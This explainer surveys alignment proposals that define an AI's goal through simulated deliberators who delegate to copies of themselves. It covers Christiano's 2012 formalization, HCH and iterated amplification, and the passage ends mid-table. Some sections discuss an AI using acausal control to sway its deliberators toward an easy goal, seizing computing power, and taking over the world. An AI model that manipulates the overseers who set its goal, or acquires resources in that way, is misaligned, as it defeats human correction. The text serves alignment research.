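# Recursive self-delegation in goals defined by simulated deliberators

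## Goals defined by what a simulated person would answer

Recursive self-delegation is a feature of some theoretical proposals for giving an artificial intelligence a goal. In these proposals, the goal is whatever a particular person would settle on under very good conditions for thinking, which usually exist only in a simulation or a thought experiment. Instead of settling on an answer, the person may hand back a new question, which goes to a fresh copy of themselves, and that copy may do the same. The literature is small and consists mostly of blog posts and their comment threads.

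### Utility functions, and the trouble with writing one

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that maximizes one estimates how likely each outcome is under each action, and takes the action with the highest average score. Suppose a delivery robot's function gives 10 to a parcel that arrives intact and on time, 6 to a late one and 0 to a broken one. One parcel in ten breaks on the fast road, so that road averages 9. Parcels always arrive late on the slow road, so it averages 6, and the robot takes the fast road. The function doesn't account for children's safety, so the robot would take the fast road even if it ran through a playground.

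The programmer can add terms for children, dogs and other people's parcels, but it is hard to see where the additions would end. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, takes human values to be too complex to program explicitly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a definition of a moral term must ultimately come down to machine operations and the contents of memory registers. *Superintelligence 20*, from a reading group on the book, reproduces the passage. Whatever a developer writes is, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), "only a proxy for the developer's true intent".

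Ernest Davis, a critic of the book whom *Superintelligence 20* quotes at length, thought this pessimism misplaced. He argued that a machine clever enough to manipulate people would need a good grasp of what people consider moral, so understanding ethics should be one of the easier problems in AI. He suggested naming some admirable people, all dead so that the AI could not tamper with their preferences, and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Davis meant this as a minimum standard, not a complete goal. But it relies on the judgment those people would have made instead of a list of values, which is close to the alternative that Bostrom and others had in mind.

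### Pointing at a judgment

Bostrom's name for that alternative is indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, has a version in one line. The utility of a world *w* is

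U(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

The "idealized" part matters because people currently make judgments without all the relevant facts and before they have finished thinking. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* illustrates the kind of improvement philosophers have in mind with questions about how a person's judgments would change if they knew more or had time to consider more arguments.

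The goal described so far is in English, which an AI would have to interpret. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, the plan of a small research organization, instead calls for a formal goal, one written entirely in mathematics. This is meant to avoid the risk that an AI's concepts may change as it learns, which would also change any goal that depends on them. Under the plan, a formal goal is good if an oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions if it had that goal. Building a limited AI that pursues the same goal well enough is a separate task.

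One commenter on the plan doubted that morality could be expressed in mathematics, because their own moral sense depended on a fuzzy recognition of features that no simple formula could compress. This objection seems right about a formula for the values themselves, but it is weaker against a formula that picks out a person, because the person already has that fuzzy recognition. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed a precise goal of this kind that was, to his knowledge, the first to be "not terrible", though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

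### A definite answer that nobody can work out

Most newcomers object at this point that no computer could run the simulation. The defenders mostly agree, and reply that no computer has to.

The digit of pi in position 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ is mathematically fixed, though no machine will ever compute it. Someone betting on it could still sensibly give each digit from 0 to 9 a one in ten chance. Guesses about a person's answers can be much better than that. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Tamsin Leake's defense of one of the later proposals, a character asks whether another person in the room is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. An exact calculation would require simulating the history of the universe up to that moment, but anyone who knows him can answer without one. On Leake's account, the AI is uncertain about an answer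 that is mathematically determined. *one-shot AI, delegating embedded agency and decision theory* makes the same point about the goal as a whole, whose exact answer stays fixed even if the AI never finds it.

An AI might have to act on such a goal before knowing what it is. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the simulated person will eventually choose utility function u₁ and a 40% chance of u₂. It can flood a valley for a reservoir, which is worth 10 under u₁ and 0 under u₂, or survey the valley first, which is worth 8 under both. Flooding has an expected value of 6 and surveying has 8, so the AI surveys. The proposals count on this sensible interim behavior, but it depends on the AI being appropriately uncertain. If the AI gave u₁ a 95% chance, flooding would have an expected value of 9.5, and the AI would flood the valley.

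Several critics worry about that second case. *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) argues optimistically that a very capable AI will end up with an excellent model of human values whatever its goal is, so the goal only has to point to those values. In response, a commenter asked what would prevent a catastrophic mistake earlier, while the AI still understood its goal poorly but was confident enough to act.

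In an older exchange under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a commenter challenged Christiano's argument that people can already tell the simulated person would rate torture badly, so an AI that reasons as well as people do would know to avoid it. The commenter imagined a definition that identifies the person by data from a brain scan, then replaced the data with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled fingerprint of it, and an instruction to search through all possible data for a match. The definition still picks out the same person, and people can still tell that torture would score badly, but an AI that cannot reverse the hash cannot reach that conclusion from the definition alone. A reply on Christiano's side was that the AI could borrow people's models of each other, or ask. The commenter doubted that a young AI could do either. The example at least shows that a goal can have a definite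 value and still be useless as a guide.

Getting an AI to pursue such a goal is a separate problem. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that training errors keep a model from perfectly satisfying its objective, however good the objective is. The discussion of *the insulated goal-program idea* includes a warning that nobody knows how to build an AI with this kind of goal, and a reply that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents, already shows how, though only to a "0th approximation" (very roughly). The proposals about self-delegation mostly set this problem aside and focus on what the goal should be.

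### Why one query may not be enough

H, or the deliberator, is the simulated person. A query is one occasion on which H receives a question, thinks for a fixed time and returns an answer. Suppose H has one day to answer the question "What should the utility function be?" A decent answer would draw on moral philosophy, economics, psychology and a fair amount of mathematics. H knows some of this, but can't learn the rest in a day and couldn't hold it all in mind at once.

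*Implementing our considered judgment*, another essay by Christiano, compares an adult deliberator with a four-year-old, whose considered view of political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. An adult with only a few seconds per question would not do well either. Christiano hoped that an adult with a few days is past some threshold, because the adult knows to ask how to approach a question before trying to answer it. But he acknowledged that a wiser being might see the adult as the adult sees the child.

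Simulating H for a long time, such as a thousand years, might make H's answers less reliable. One commenter under *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagined a person shut in a box for life to answer a single obvious moral question. After ten years, the prisoner might be resentful or mentally ill, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could make the surroundings pleasant, which would reduce the misery, but conceded that the person's values might change in other ways. Another remedy is to keep each query short and use many of them. A fresh copy of H starts each day rested and with the same character as the day before, but remembers none of the previous copy's work beyond what the question includes.

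### The rule

Self-delegation lets H decide whether another query is needed. The whole procedure fits in three lines.

- Ask H the question *q*.
- If the reply is FINAL *u*, the result is *u*.
- If the reply is CALL *q′*, start again with *q′*.

If the reply H(*q*) is a final answer, written FINAL *u*, then Result(*q*) = *u*. If the reply is CALL *q′*, then Result(*q*) = Result(*q′*).

The first question, *q₀*, is "What should the utility function be?" H reads and sketches all day, and by evening has draft A, which adds up everyone's years of healthy life. H doesn't trust the draft, so H replies CALL *q₁*, where *q₁* repeats the original question, includes draft A, and adds the note "Look for an awful world that this scores highly."

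A new copy of H opens *q₁* with no memory of writing it. By lunch it has found the awful world, which is full of healthy people under permanent sedation. It writes draft B, which counts only the years people spend awake and living as they choose. The copy replies CALL *q₂*, where *q₂* contains draft B, the sedation case and twenty more cases to try.

The third copy works through the cases, finds that B holds up, and replies FINAL B. So Result(*q₀*) = Result(*q₁*) = Result(*q₂*) = B. Draft A was never the goal. An AI with this goal does not need to run any of the three queries, since its task is to estimate what their final result would be.

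The rule does not make the drafts improve. If the second copy had misread the note and made the draft worse, the first copy would no longer have been there to object.

### Handing over and asking for help

CALL is a hand-over call. Once H makes it, H is finished, and whatever the next copy returns becomes the result. With a sub-question call, the caller gets the answer back and uses it to finish their own. *Implementing our considered judgment* uses both patterns, and small versions of each are easy to follow by hand.

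As an example of the hand-over call, suppose H can do only one addition per query and the task is 4 + 7 + 5. The first copy receives "total 0, still to add 4, 7, 5" and passes on "total 4, still to add 7, 5". The second passes on "total 11, still to add 5", and the third passes on "total 16, nothing left". The fourth replies FINAL 16. In Christiano's version, H advances a computation by one step and then asks for the result of the rest, which works for any computation whose working memory fits in a one-gigabyte file.

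Christiano's example of sub-questions is chess. To find out whether White wins from some position, H asks about the position after each possible move, and White wins if at least one of those is a win for White. A smaller game can be worked through in full. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out whether the player to move wins with three counters, H asks one copy about a pile of two and another about a pile of one. Both copies answer that the player to move wins, because that player can take all the counters at once. Either move from three therefore leaves the opponent in a winning position, so H answers no.

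In the addition chain, no copy needs to know how the total got to 11, and the chain can run far longer than any one person could work. But only what is written down survives. A hunch that the second copy never wrote down is lost, and no one remains who could compare the result with what the first copy wanted. In the counter game, the caller is still there when the replies arrive, so if one looks odd, H can rephrase the question and ask again, or discard the reply. But the caller also has only one day, and must make the final decision despite possibly being unable to follow the best replies.

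Each kind of call can partly imitate the other. A caller who passes on a reply unread has in effect handed over the problem. A copy in a chain can write "when this part is done, return to the main problem" into its message, and a later copy will return to it, but will know the main problem only from the notes.

### Where the calls stop

A base case is a question that H answers without calling anyone. A pile of one counter is a base case in the game above, and checkmate is one in chess.

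A set of calls is well-founded if every line of calls ends after finitely many steps. The counter game is well-founded because each move makes the pile smaller. If the rules let a player put a counter back, a line of calls could go from three counters to two and back to three, and never end.

A fixed point is a value that satisfies a definition referring to itself. "The number equal to half of itself" has one fixed point, 0. "The number equal to itself plus one" has none, and every number satisfies "the number equal to itself". *Implementing our considered judgment* applies the idea to all of a person's answers together. Let J be a function that answers questions, and let R[J] be the answers the person would give if they could consult J. When J = R[J], the person gives the same answers as J after consulting it, and Christiano calls that J the person's considered judgment.

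If the calls are well-founded and H always answers the same question in the same way, the base cases determine every other result, so there is exactly one fixed point. A loop has no base case to determine its result. For example, if H replies to *q* with CALL *q*, the rule gives Result(*q*) = Result(*q*), which any utility function satisfies.

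## Christiano's 2012 proposal of one simulated person who returns a utility

Christiano's 2012 proposal uses a single query. One simulated person gets an unlimited computer and as much time as they like, then submits a number that serves as the AI's utility. Any delegation happens inside the simulation, where the person can run copies of themselves before submitting the number.

Christiano thought that a catastrophe might be close, so people should concentrate on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to the simulated person, who would have more time. By calling the goal "not terrible", he meant only that it doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without caveats or restrictions. When he presented the idea on the forum LessWrong, he told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values, but that the definition was at least precise enough to attract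 concrete objections, and it attracted many.

### Picking out the person

The first ingredient is H, a mathematical description of a particular human brain. Nobody can write that description by hand, so the definition starts from data about a volunteer, such as detailed brain scans, and H is the simplest model that accounts for the data.

"Simplest" has a standard mathematical meaning. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data *D* is the length of the shortest program that prints *D*:

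K(*D*) = min { length(*p*) : *p* prints *D* }.

If the scans fill 10 trillion bits, a program that just lists them is about that long. A program that describes a working brain and calculates what the scanner would have recorded might need only 3 trillion bits. The search selects this shorter program. Unlike the list, it is useful because it can also calculate how the brain would respond to things that never happened during the scan. Trying every program in order of length is infeasible in practice, but the definition only requires that a shortest one exist.

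In the 2012 version the volunteer sits in a box, which gives the model a clear record of what went in and what came out. Bostrom called this the "crypt". Christiano later said the box had never really been necessary.

Christiano (2011) had already warned, in *Hazards for formal specifications*, that the shortest program may not be a model of the person. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, a program can simulate all of physics from the beginning and point to the brain's location. If the physics takes a million bits and the pointer a thousand, the total is far less than 3 trillion, so the search would select this program, even though it describes the whole universe rather than the human alone. The program reproduces what the volunteer did in the scanner. It does not show what they would do at a terminal where they never sat, which the proposal depends on.

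Christiano saw a similar hazard if someone with far greater resources is simulating the person. The shortest program might then include the simulator, who could make the model match every scan but behave differently once it was choosing an AI's goal.

Another worry was that minds are fragile, so a small mistake would ruin a model of one. Christiano thought fragility made the job easier, because a slightly wrong model of a brain soon makes wrong predictions and can be ruled out. This is a good answer to the worry about accidental errors, but not to the hazards raised in 2011, where the wrong model fits the data perfectly.

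### The unlimited computer

The second ingredient, T, is the computer that H uses through a virtual terminal, and it does only what H tells it to do. One reader took T for some kind of intelligent machine and worried that it might alter the person to make its explanations simpler. Christiano replied that he meant only an idealized computer running a simple program. Either the definition of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, or a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory would be enough to define T.

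H and T run together until H submits a value between 0 and 1, which is the AI's utility U.

In one possible run, H reads the instructions and programs a comfortable house to work in. H then launches ten copies of themselves as colleagues and recruits specialists by simulating a planet like Earth. Christiano expected a community of this sort to be among H's first projects. After a thousand simulated years, the group has written a scoring program. They simulate our world, including the AI and its decisions, and the program gives that history a score of 0.73. H submits this score, so U = 0.73.

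### One outer call, with any others inside it

In the notation used earlier, H's reply to *q₀* is always FINAL. The definition does not need the CALL rule, because H can make both sub-question and hand-over calls to copies running inside T.

The advantage is that the definition of U refers to H and T but never to U itself, so a circular equation such as Result(*q*) = Result(*q*) can't arise at the outer level. If H submits something, U has exactly one value.

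H might never submit anything, though. An endless program could hang the terminal, which would be catastrophic because the AI would have no goal. A reader asked why H couldn't kill the program, as people do in ordinary Python. Christiano answered that people kill a program when it takes more than a few seconds, and T could likewise stop anything that ran for more than a million years. But he also wanted H to be able to run programs however much computation they needed, and any fixed limit rules some of them out. A perfect safeguard would have to tell endless programs from very long ones, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

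One suggestion was to give T a halting oracle, an extra instruction that correctly determines whether an ordinary program will stop. No real computer could have one, but the definition would still be precise. The oracle would make U harder for the AI to reason about, though perhaps only slightly compared with the existing difficulty. It also couldn't settle every question about programs that use the oracle, and H would probably want to write some of those. Self-reference could therefore appear in H's programs even if the outer definition avoids it.

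The larger problem is that H starts alone. One commenter thought it far too hard for one person to create other people in the simulation, organize them into a productive society, and keep everyone's values from drifting, including their own. Another expected chaos in the technical sense, with small early choices about the surroundings shaping everything afterwards. Designing a whole world for oneself might change a person as much as an untested drug would. H would also be tempted to program an attractive companion and put off the assignment indefinitely.

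Christiano himself raised the problem that H would soon realize they were in a hypothetical situation, and might then change their mind about how much people in hypotheticals matter. This could affect how H treats their colleagues, who are all people in hypotheticals. Another commenter doubted that H would simulate an Earth at all, because no moral person would knowingly run a brute-force search that created terrible worlds along the way. If that is right, H loses one way of finding colleagues.

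Short queries with a fresh copy each day would limit some of this drift. H can set up the same routine inside T, but the definition doesn't require it, and H would have to think of it before drifting very far.

### A number or a function

Christiano mentioned, in a parenthesis under his LessWrong post, that his simulated process would probably return a number, which the AI would try to control, rather than a utility function. A function such as *x*² + 1 has no value until someone supplies *x*, whereas 7² + 1 is a number, 50. Some readers missed this distinction. One, summarizing the proposal to check their understanding, described U as taking a description of the universe and returning a score between 0 and 1.

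It is odd to ask an AI to maximize a value that is already fixed, and this works only if the AI's own decision is part of the calculation that determines the value. Suppose the AI can either plant a forest or pave the land, and expects the deliberators to simulate a world that contains the AI. Its simulated double will make the same decision it does. If the AI plants, the deliberators will see it planting and return about 0.9. If it paves, they will return about 0.2. The AI therefore plants, which is the only reason U was 0.9 all along.

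This reasoning belongs to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure occurs. Christiano doubted whether particular versions of the theory would let an AI draw the right conclusions about H and T, but he expected that a properly formulated version would.

Returning a number is attractive because nobody has to say beforehand what a utility function should be about. The deliberators can work out whether it should be about the whole history of the universe, many possible universes, or something nobody has thought of yet. They can also control the AI's behavior in detail. For example, they could watch it reason about them and return a high number only if it replaced itself with a safer kind of agent.

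A commenter who liked much of the plan thought this part couldn't be right. The commenter argued that a closed calculation can't contain a complete map of the world, so the goal has to include the process of making observations. The commenter also questioned whether a single real number could express everything the deliberators might want to compare. The first objection is serious because the deliberators can't observe our world after the scan and would have to find it among all the worlds they could simulate, whereas an AI with a function to apply could observe our world directly.

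In later discussions, Christiano had H instead return a function V : actions → [0, 1], which scores each action the AI might take. The people who set up the query still don't have to decide what kind of thing a utility function is, because they only need to know the AI's possible actions. But Christiano's essay on Arbital leaves open whether scoring actions is good enough. Let U(*w*) be the value of a world and U′(*a*) the value of an action. Maximizing the expected value of U(*w*) might be a very useful principle for organizing an AI, and it is unclear whether maximizing the expected value of U′(*a*) could replace it. An AI using U(*w*) can predict the outcome of a new plan and then score it, but U′(*a*) already includes a judgment about the outcome, so an AI using it has to guess the outcome and its value together.

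### Whether the AI could influence its own goal

If the AI's decisions can affect the number, they might also affect the people who choose it. A commenter in the LessWrong thread worried that the AI could use acausal control to get them to give it an easy goal. Control is acausal when no signal passes between two parties, but one takes into account what the other would do.

Suppose the deliberators are choosing between a demanding standard, under which only a very good world scores 0.9, and a lax one, under which any world scores 1. They simulate the AI under each standard and see that it works hard for people under the lax one and does nothing useful under the demanding one. The deliberators might reasonably settle for the lax standard, and the AI would have gained an easy goal without sending anything into the simulation. On reflection, the commenter thought this was a strong argument against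 indirect normativity in general, whether the person returns a number, a function or anything else.

The reply was that the simulation should take no input from the AI, which would then have no control over it, and should deliver its result blindly. This reverses the familiar "AI box" problem, since the aim is to keep a dangerous AI out rather than in. The deliberators should also avoid running the AI inside T, but this isn't a new problem, because they have the same reason to avoid running any other dangerous AI there.

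Christiano partly agreed, but said that once the deliberators were powerful enough, they would let the AI into the simulation to control it. He saw no real difference between giving the AI a function to maximize and running that function inside the simulation to return its value. The defender of the blind simulation replied that the AI should be able to affect the final value, since otherwise it would have nothing to work for, but shouldn't be able to affect the researchers who decide how to calculate that value. Another participant took Christiano to mean that this restriction was a safety rule, which the deliberators might relax once they understood enough theory to reason about the AI safely.

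Deliberators who return a function can finish it without thinking about what this particular AI will do, but those who return a bare number can't, because the number has to depend on the AI's conduct. Deliberators who return a number could still settle on a scoring program without looking at the AI, and then run it on a world that contains the AI. That would protect the standard from bargaining, provided that nobody revised the program after seeing the score. The definition doesn't include a way to enforce this, so it is one more rule that H would have to set up alone.

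One commenter suggested treating the arrangement as a trade. The AI has power over our world but cares only about the number that comes out of H and T. The deliberators choose that number and care about our world, which they can't affect directly. So the AI makes our world a good place, and in return they give it a high score. This requires the deliberators to be able to predict the AI, since they otherwise couldn't tell whether it was keeping its side of the bargain. Another objection was that if human values turn out to be largely selfish, the deliberators might ask the AI to look after their simulated selves instead of the biological humans outside.

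### The cost of reasoning about the goal

An AI with this goal doesn't have to run the simulation, but it might try to. An early commenter feared that it would consume the universe for computing power to find out what H submits. Another commenter was less worried, because an AI that could work out that it should take over the world for the sake of the number could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. This commenter was more concerned that an AI starting with a realistic amount of computing power might not manage to do anything at all.

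In a later discussion of goal-directed AI, a critic who was developing a rival proposal stated that concern in technical terms. The critic called a predictor of a function optimal if no efficient method could do better. Every function has an optimal predictor, but it may rely on hints prepared in advance, and preparing them can take as much computation as calculating the function itself. For some classes of function, an optimal predictor needs no hints. The critic concluded that any goal an AI could feasibly pursue probably belongs to one of those classes.

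How long it takes to score an action under Christiano's goal depends on the language in which H may answer. Scoring would be quick if H could only fill in a table of actions and scores, but if H can submit any program, scoring a single action may take as long as that program takes to run. Whatever the language, the simulation itself also takes computation, because the AI first has to work out what H submitted.

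That amount of computation is a constant because it doesn't grow with *n*, the size of the AI's task, and complexity theory mostly ignores constants. A method that takes *n*² + *C* steps counts as efficient however large *C* is, but if *C* is 10³⁰⁰, no physical computer will ever finish. The critic expected that the agent could in theory improve itself without limit, but would take infeasibly long to become useful.

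The critic considered one possible solution. If optimal predictors that needed no hints existed for all of EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, the number of steps required would be only polynomial in the logarithm of *C*. For *C* = 10³⁰⁰, the logarithm in base 2 is about 1,000, and even cubing it gives only about a billion steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. The critic thought such predictors unlikely to exist, and saw no structure in Christiano's simulation that would let a more specialized predictor work instead.

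Christiano agreed that no known technique could produce an AI with so abstract a goal, and that an optimal predictor was almost certainly out of reach. But he didn't think the AI needed one. He argued that people can work effectively toward abstractly defined goals while being as good as anyone at staying alive and acquiring resources. The critic replied that people can do this only for special goals. For instance, human intuition about mathematical statements comes from statements with short proofs or refutations, and would be very poor on arbitrary ones. Christiano answered with the example of a reflective process that is too complex to simulate and not constrained by any short proof. A person could still try their best to maximize its output, and he thought that would be good enough as long as they did well on shorter-term problems such as gathering resources.

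His answer is convincing about the early stages. But gathering resources helps with almost any goal, so an AI could be excellent at it without having any idea what H would submit. A person given the same task would fall back on their own sense of what thoughtful people want, while an AI with only the formal definition might have nothing comparable.

The critic proposed inferring a person's values directly, without the virtual environment or the long deliberation, by finding the utility function that makes the person look most like an intelligent agent pursuing it. Christiano doubted that this avoided the difficulty, because an AI can have a complete description of a goal and still be unable to tell which actions serve it. For example, someone might strongly object to messages that contain hidden messages. The objection is easy to state, but a well-hidden message looks just like random noise,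 so the AI can't check its own output for one.

He also asked how the method would handle a committee that hadn't yet reached a sensible compromise. The right answer seemed to be whatever the members would agree to after discussion, and he saw no way to get that from their current decisions except by working out how the discussion would go. His own approach needed only predictions of what the members would conclude, not a theory of how their minds worked. The critic thought a good enough method could recover those conclusions without specifying the deliberation in detail, but came to see long hypothetical deliberation as a possible way to define preferences over actions.

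By then Christiano was skeptical of this family of goals and considered it at best a fallback in case nothing with more direct feedback worked. He also changed the design in 2021 partly because he doubted whether an AI could reason about such an abstract definition.

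## HCH and iterated amplification, where copies report back

In the 2012 proposal, H starts alone in the simulation and has to think of working with copies. A few years later, Christiano wrote the copies into the definition. Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that first appeared in January 2016, imagined a man named Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". As a definition,

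HCH(*q*) = Hugh's answer to *q* when he can put questions to HCH.

All of Hugh's calls are sub-question calls, so he writes the answer himself.

### Dividing up a question

Suppose someone asks Hugh to prove a conjecture. He can't, but he sees that he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks a copy of himself to prove each one. The copy working on A gets stuck too, and asks for proofs of three smaller lemmas. One of these is easy, so the copy who receives it proves it without asking anyone and sends the proof back. The copy working on A combines it with the other two proofs and reports to Hugh. A copy can also report no progress, in which case Hugh can look for different lemmas. Copies on different branches never talk to each other, so they may prove the same useful lemma thousands of times.

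As in the counter game, the questions have to keep getting smaller. If Hugh passes on his question unchanged, HCH may have many fixed points.

One reader argued that if Hugh delegates only smaller questions and does the rest himself, he gets the answer he would have reached unaided, but faster. That would be a success for Christiano's purpose. He offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he conceded it had plenty of problems. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier version of the text, makes the same limited claim.

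The definition of HCH is precise partly because it requires only a description of Hugh and the time he gets for each question, say one day, so no copy has to deliberate for centuries. By contrast, "what Hugh would think after 10,000 years" leaves open where he lives, whom he talks to and whether he stays sane.

Choosing a house shows how many copies, each working for a short day, might replace one long search. With 200 cities, 20 neighborhoods in each and 10 features to check, one person checking a feature a day would need 40,000 days, or about 110 years. In HCH, each copy can check one feature, while other copies combine the ten reports on a neighborhood and others compare neighborhoods in pairs until only one is left. All the copies share Hugh's tastes, which helps them weigh a short commute against a dull street.

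A critic of the comparison between HCH and a person who thinks for a very long time called HCH an infinite bureaucracy, in which nobody thinks for long and everything depends on whether the thinking can be split into small pieces. Defenders mostly agreed. They had meant the comparison to describe what HCH might achieve, and they didn't know whether it would. The house-hunting example may make the comparison look better than it is, because a copy can check the schools in one town without knowing anything about the rents in another.

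A wise and benevolent Hugh might not answer the question he is given. If he is asked to check a lemma but knows how to prevent a disaster, he may decide that the reader needs to hear about the disaster instead. This matters less when the question is "What should the utility function be?", since few things are more important. But copies far down the tree receive much less important questions, and the copies above them need the answers.

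### Strong HCH

In the version described so far, sometimes called weak HCH, a copy disappears after replying. If the reply is unclear, Hugh has to explain everything again to a new copy. Strong HCH lets him continue the conversation with the same copy. It also lets messages contain pointers, which are labels that stand for an earlier message or a particular copy without showing its contents.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organization that studied how to divide up thinking, explains how Hugh keeps track of the copies he consults. He starts with @1, a copy who hasn't read anything yet. He asks @1 a question and receives a reply together with a pointer to @2, the same copy with a memory of that exchange. A follow-up question to @2 produces @3. But @2 still exists, so Hugh can go back and ask it a different follow-up, which it will answer without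 knowing about the first. This would be useful for cross-examining an adviser, because Hugh could try a leading question and a neutral one on the same state of mind.

Pointers let workers handle material too long for anyone to read. Nobody could read a list of a million numbers in the 15 minutes Ought gives each worker, let alone sort it. With pointers, a worker can receive "sort the list #1", look at the first few entries, and pass the rest on unread. A worker can also receive "What is #1 times #2?" and delegate the multiplication without learning the numbers.

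Strong HCH has a drawback when a trained model replaces the copies. If the model is already more capable than Hugh, he could give it the whole question and then tell the same copy to keep going. One commenter pointed out that Hugh would then no longer be dividing the problem into pieces, and that division was supposed to keep the process safe. People could tell Hugh not to do this, but the commenter suspected that the stronger version gains capability by giving up some security.

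### Ten levels of ten questions

Another commenter asked Christiano how well HCH would do with limited resources. Each person would get one day and ten questions, and the tree would have ten levels in total. The person at the top asks ten copies, who ask a hundred, and so on down to a billion copies on the bottom level. Altogether they work for

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 person-days,

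which is about 3 million person-years.

Christiano replied that it depended on the person, but guessed that this was roughly comparable to starting without calculus and arriving at general relativity, at least if the copies could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what people at each level would be doing all day. Christiano didn't answer in the thread.

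That question is harder to answer because about 90% of the work happens on the bottom level, where people have one day and nobody to ask. Everyone else can read at most ten replies. A student normally needs months of practice to become fluent in calculus. No one in the tree has months, so the tree would have to use calculus without containing anyone who is good at it.

Some of this is possible. A copy can receive the rule "to differentiate *x*ⁿ, write *n* times *x*ⁿ⁻¹", apply it to *x*⁵ and return 5*x*⁴ without knowing what a derivative is for. It is less clear how the tree would discover that gravity might be curved geometry, because someone has to notice that the two subjects fit together, and knowing both would help. Christiano's guess may be right, but the 3 million years are weak support for it, because nobody in the tree experiences more than one day of them.

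The same disagreement came up over a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but can't write it in legal language, and the lawyer doesn't know the business. A critic expected an owner trained in law to write a better contract than the owner and a lawyer working together. A defender suggested that an untrained owner could do as well after a year of study, and that a team of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the owner might do as well without the year. The critic objected that adding more people is not the same as giving one person more time. Choosing a utility function is similar, because H knows what people care about but lacks the mathematics to write it down.

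### Versions that someone could build

Nobody can run a billion copies of Hugh, so Christiano also defined versions that rely on real algorithms. If P is a prediction algorithm, then

HCHᴾ(*q*) = P's prediction of what Hugh would say about *q* after consulting HCHᴾ.

HCHᴾ is different from P's prediction of HCH. Suppose the question is whether 2¹²⁷ − 1 is prime, and P has learned from an encyclopedia that it is. If P's task is to predict HCH, it can infer that an enormous tree of careful people would get this right, so it predicts "yes". For HCHᴾ, it has to predict what Hugh would say after a day with a machine that is only as good as P. If Hugh would ask about possible factors, get some muddled replies and give up, the correct prediction is "I don't know".

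Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general but to be easier to implement. The real Hugh can answer questions using the current machine, and the developers can compare his answers with P's predictions. They can't do this with HCH itself, because nobody can look up what it would answer.

Another version, max-HCHᴬ, uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A, which learns by trial and error to produce the outputs that a human will evaluate most highly. The human can consult max-HCHᴬ before evaluating them. Christiano also described a market version, in which traders predict what a human will say after consulting the market.

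These systems can't be more capable than the algorithm or the traders inside them. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its algorithm, but the other two probably couldn't match theirs. He was unsure whether any of the three would keep reflecting the human's judgment. A person who refuses to act on replies they can't understand is more likely to stay in control but will benefit less from the machine.

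An algorithm could instead maximize the score that HCH itself would give to its output. Christiano thought this much more likely to produce good actions than max-HCHᴬ, but no one could supply the scores to train it.

### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Iterated amplification is a training method that approaches HCH one level at a time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described it as a loop with a person H and a model X. H receives a question and asks X a sub-question. After reading the reply, H asks another, and after a fixed number of these H writes an answer. They called this combination of H and copies of X Amplify^H(X). X then learns to imitate its answers, and the loop starts again with the improved X:

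Xₙ₊₁ = a model trained to imitate Amplify^H(Xₙ).

At first X answers at random, so H gets no help and X₁ learns to answer only the questions that H can answer alone. X₂ learns to imitate H assisted by X₁, which approximates a tree with two levels. If H asks ten questions each time and every imitation is perfect, X₁₀ matches a tree with ten levels. To answer one training question for X₁₀, H works for a day and calls X₉ ten times. Each call replaces a tree with nine levels, or 111,111,111 person-days, so the ten calls and H's own day represent 1,111,111,111 person-days in total.

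In practice, training runs continuously rather than in separate rounds. To save H's time, another model learns to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines the replies. This model should need less data than X because it never has to solve a whole problem.

The finished model may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, rather than splitting it up as the tree does. Christiano and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. But it also means a person checking an answer can't just look up which copy got which question.

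The method depends on H and several copies of X doing better together than one copy alone. The collaboration can be inefficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. Christiano and colleagues compared this to human organizations, which often outperform individuals even though their members have conflicting interests. Copies of X would not need to be managed around such conflicts.

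*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* describes a pattern in which Christiano's replies to an objection resolve part of it locally but seem to make other difficulties worse. The critic saw no concrete setup in which the whole scheme works at once, and didn't consider the difficulties minor or technical.

### Five puzzles with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five kinds of mathematical puzzle, with a hand-written algorithm in place of H. One puzzle is to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied *k* times. For 12 shuffles, the algorithm asks where the item is after 6, then asks where an item starting from that position would be after 6 more. For 13, it looks up one additional step. X learns only from these combined answers and never sees an answer key for the hard questions.

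| Puzzle | Typical question | Calls to the hand-written algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | Where is item *x* after *k* shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | What is the value of variable *x*? | 6,000 |
| Labeled trees | Which label belongs to the tree containing point *x*? | 20,000 |
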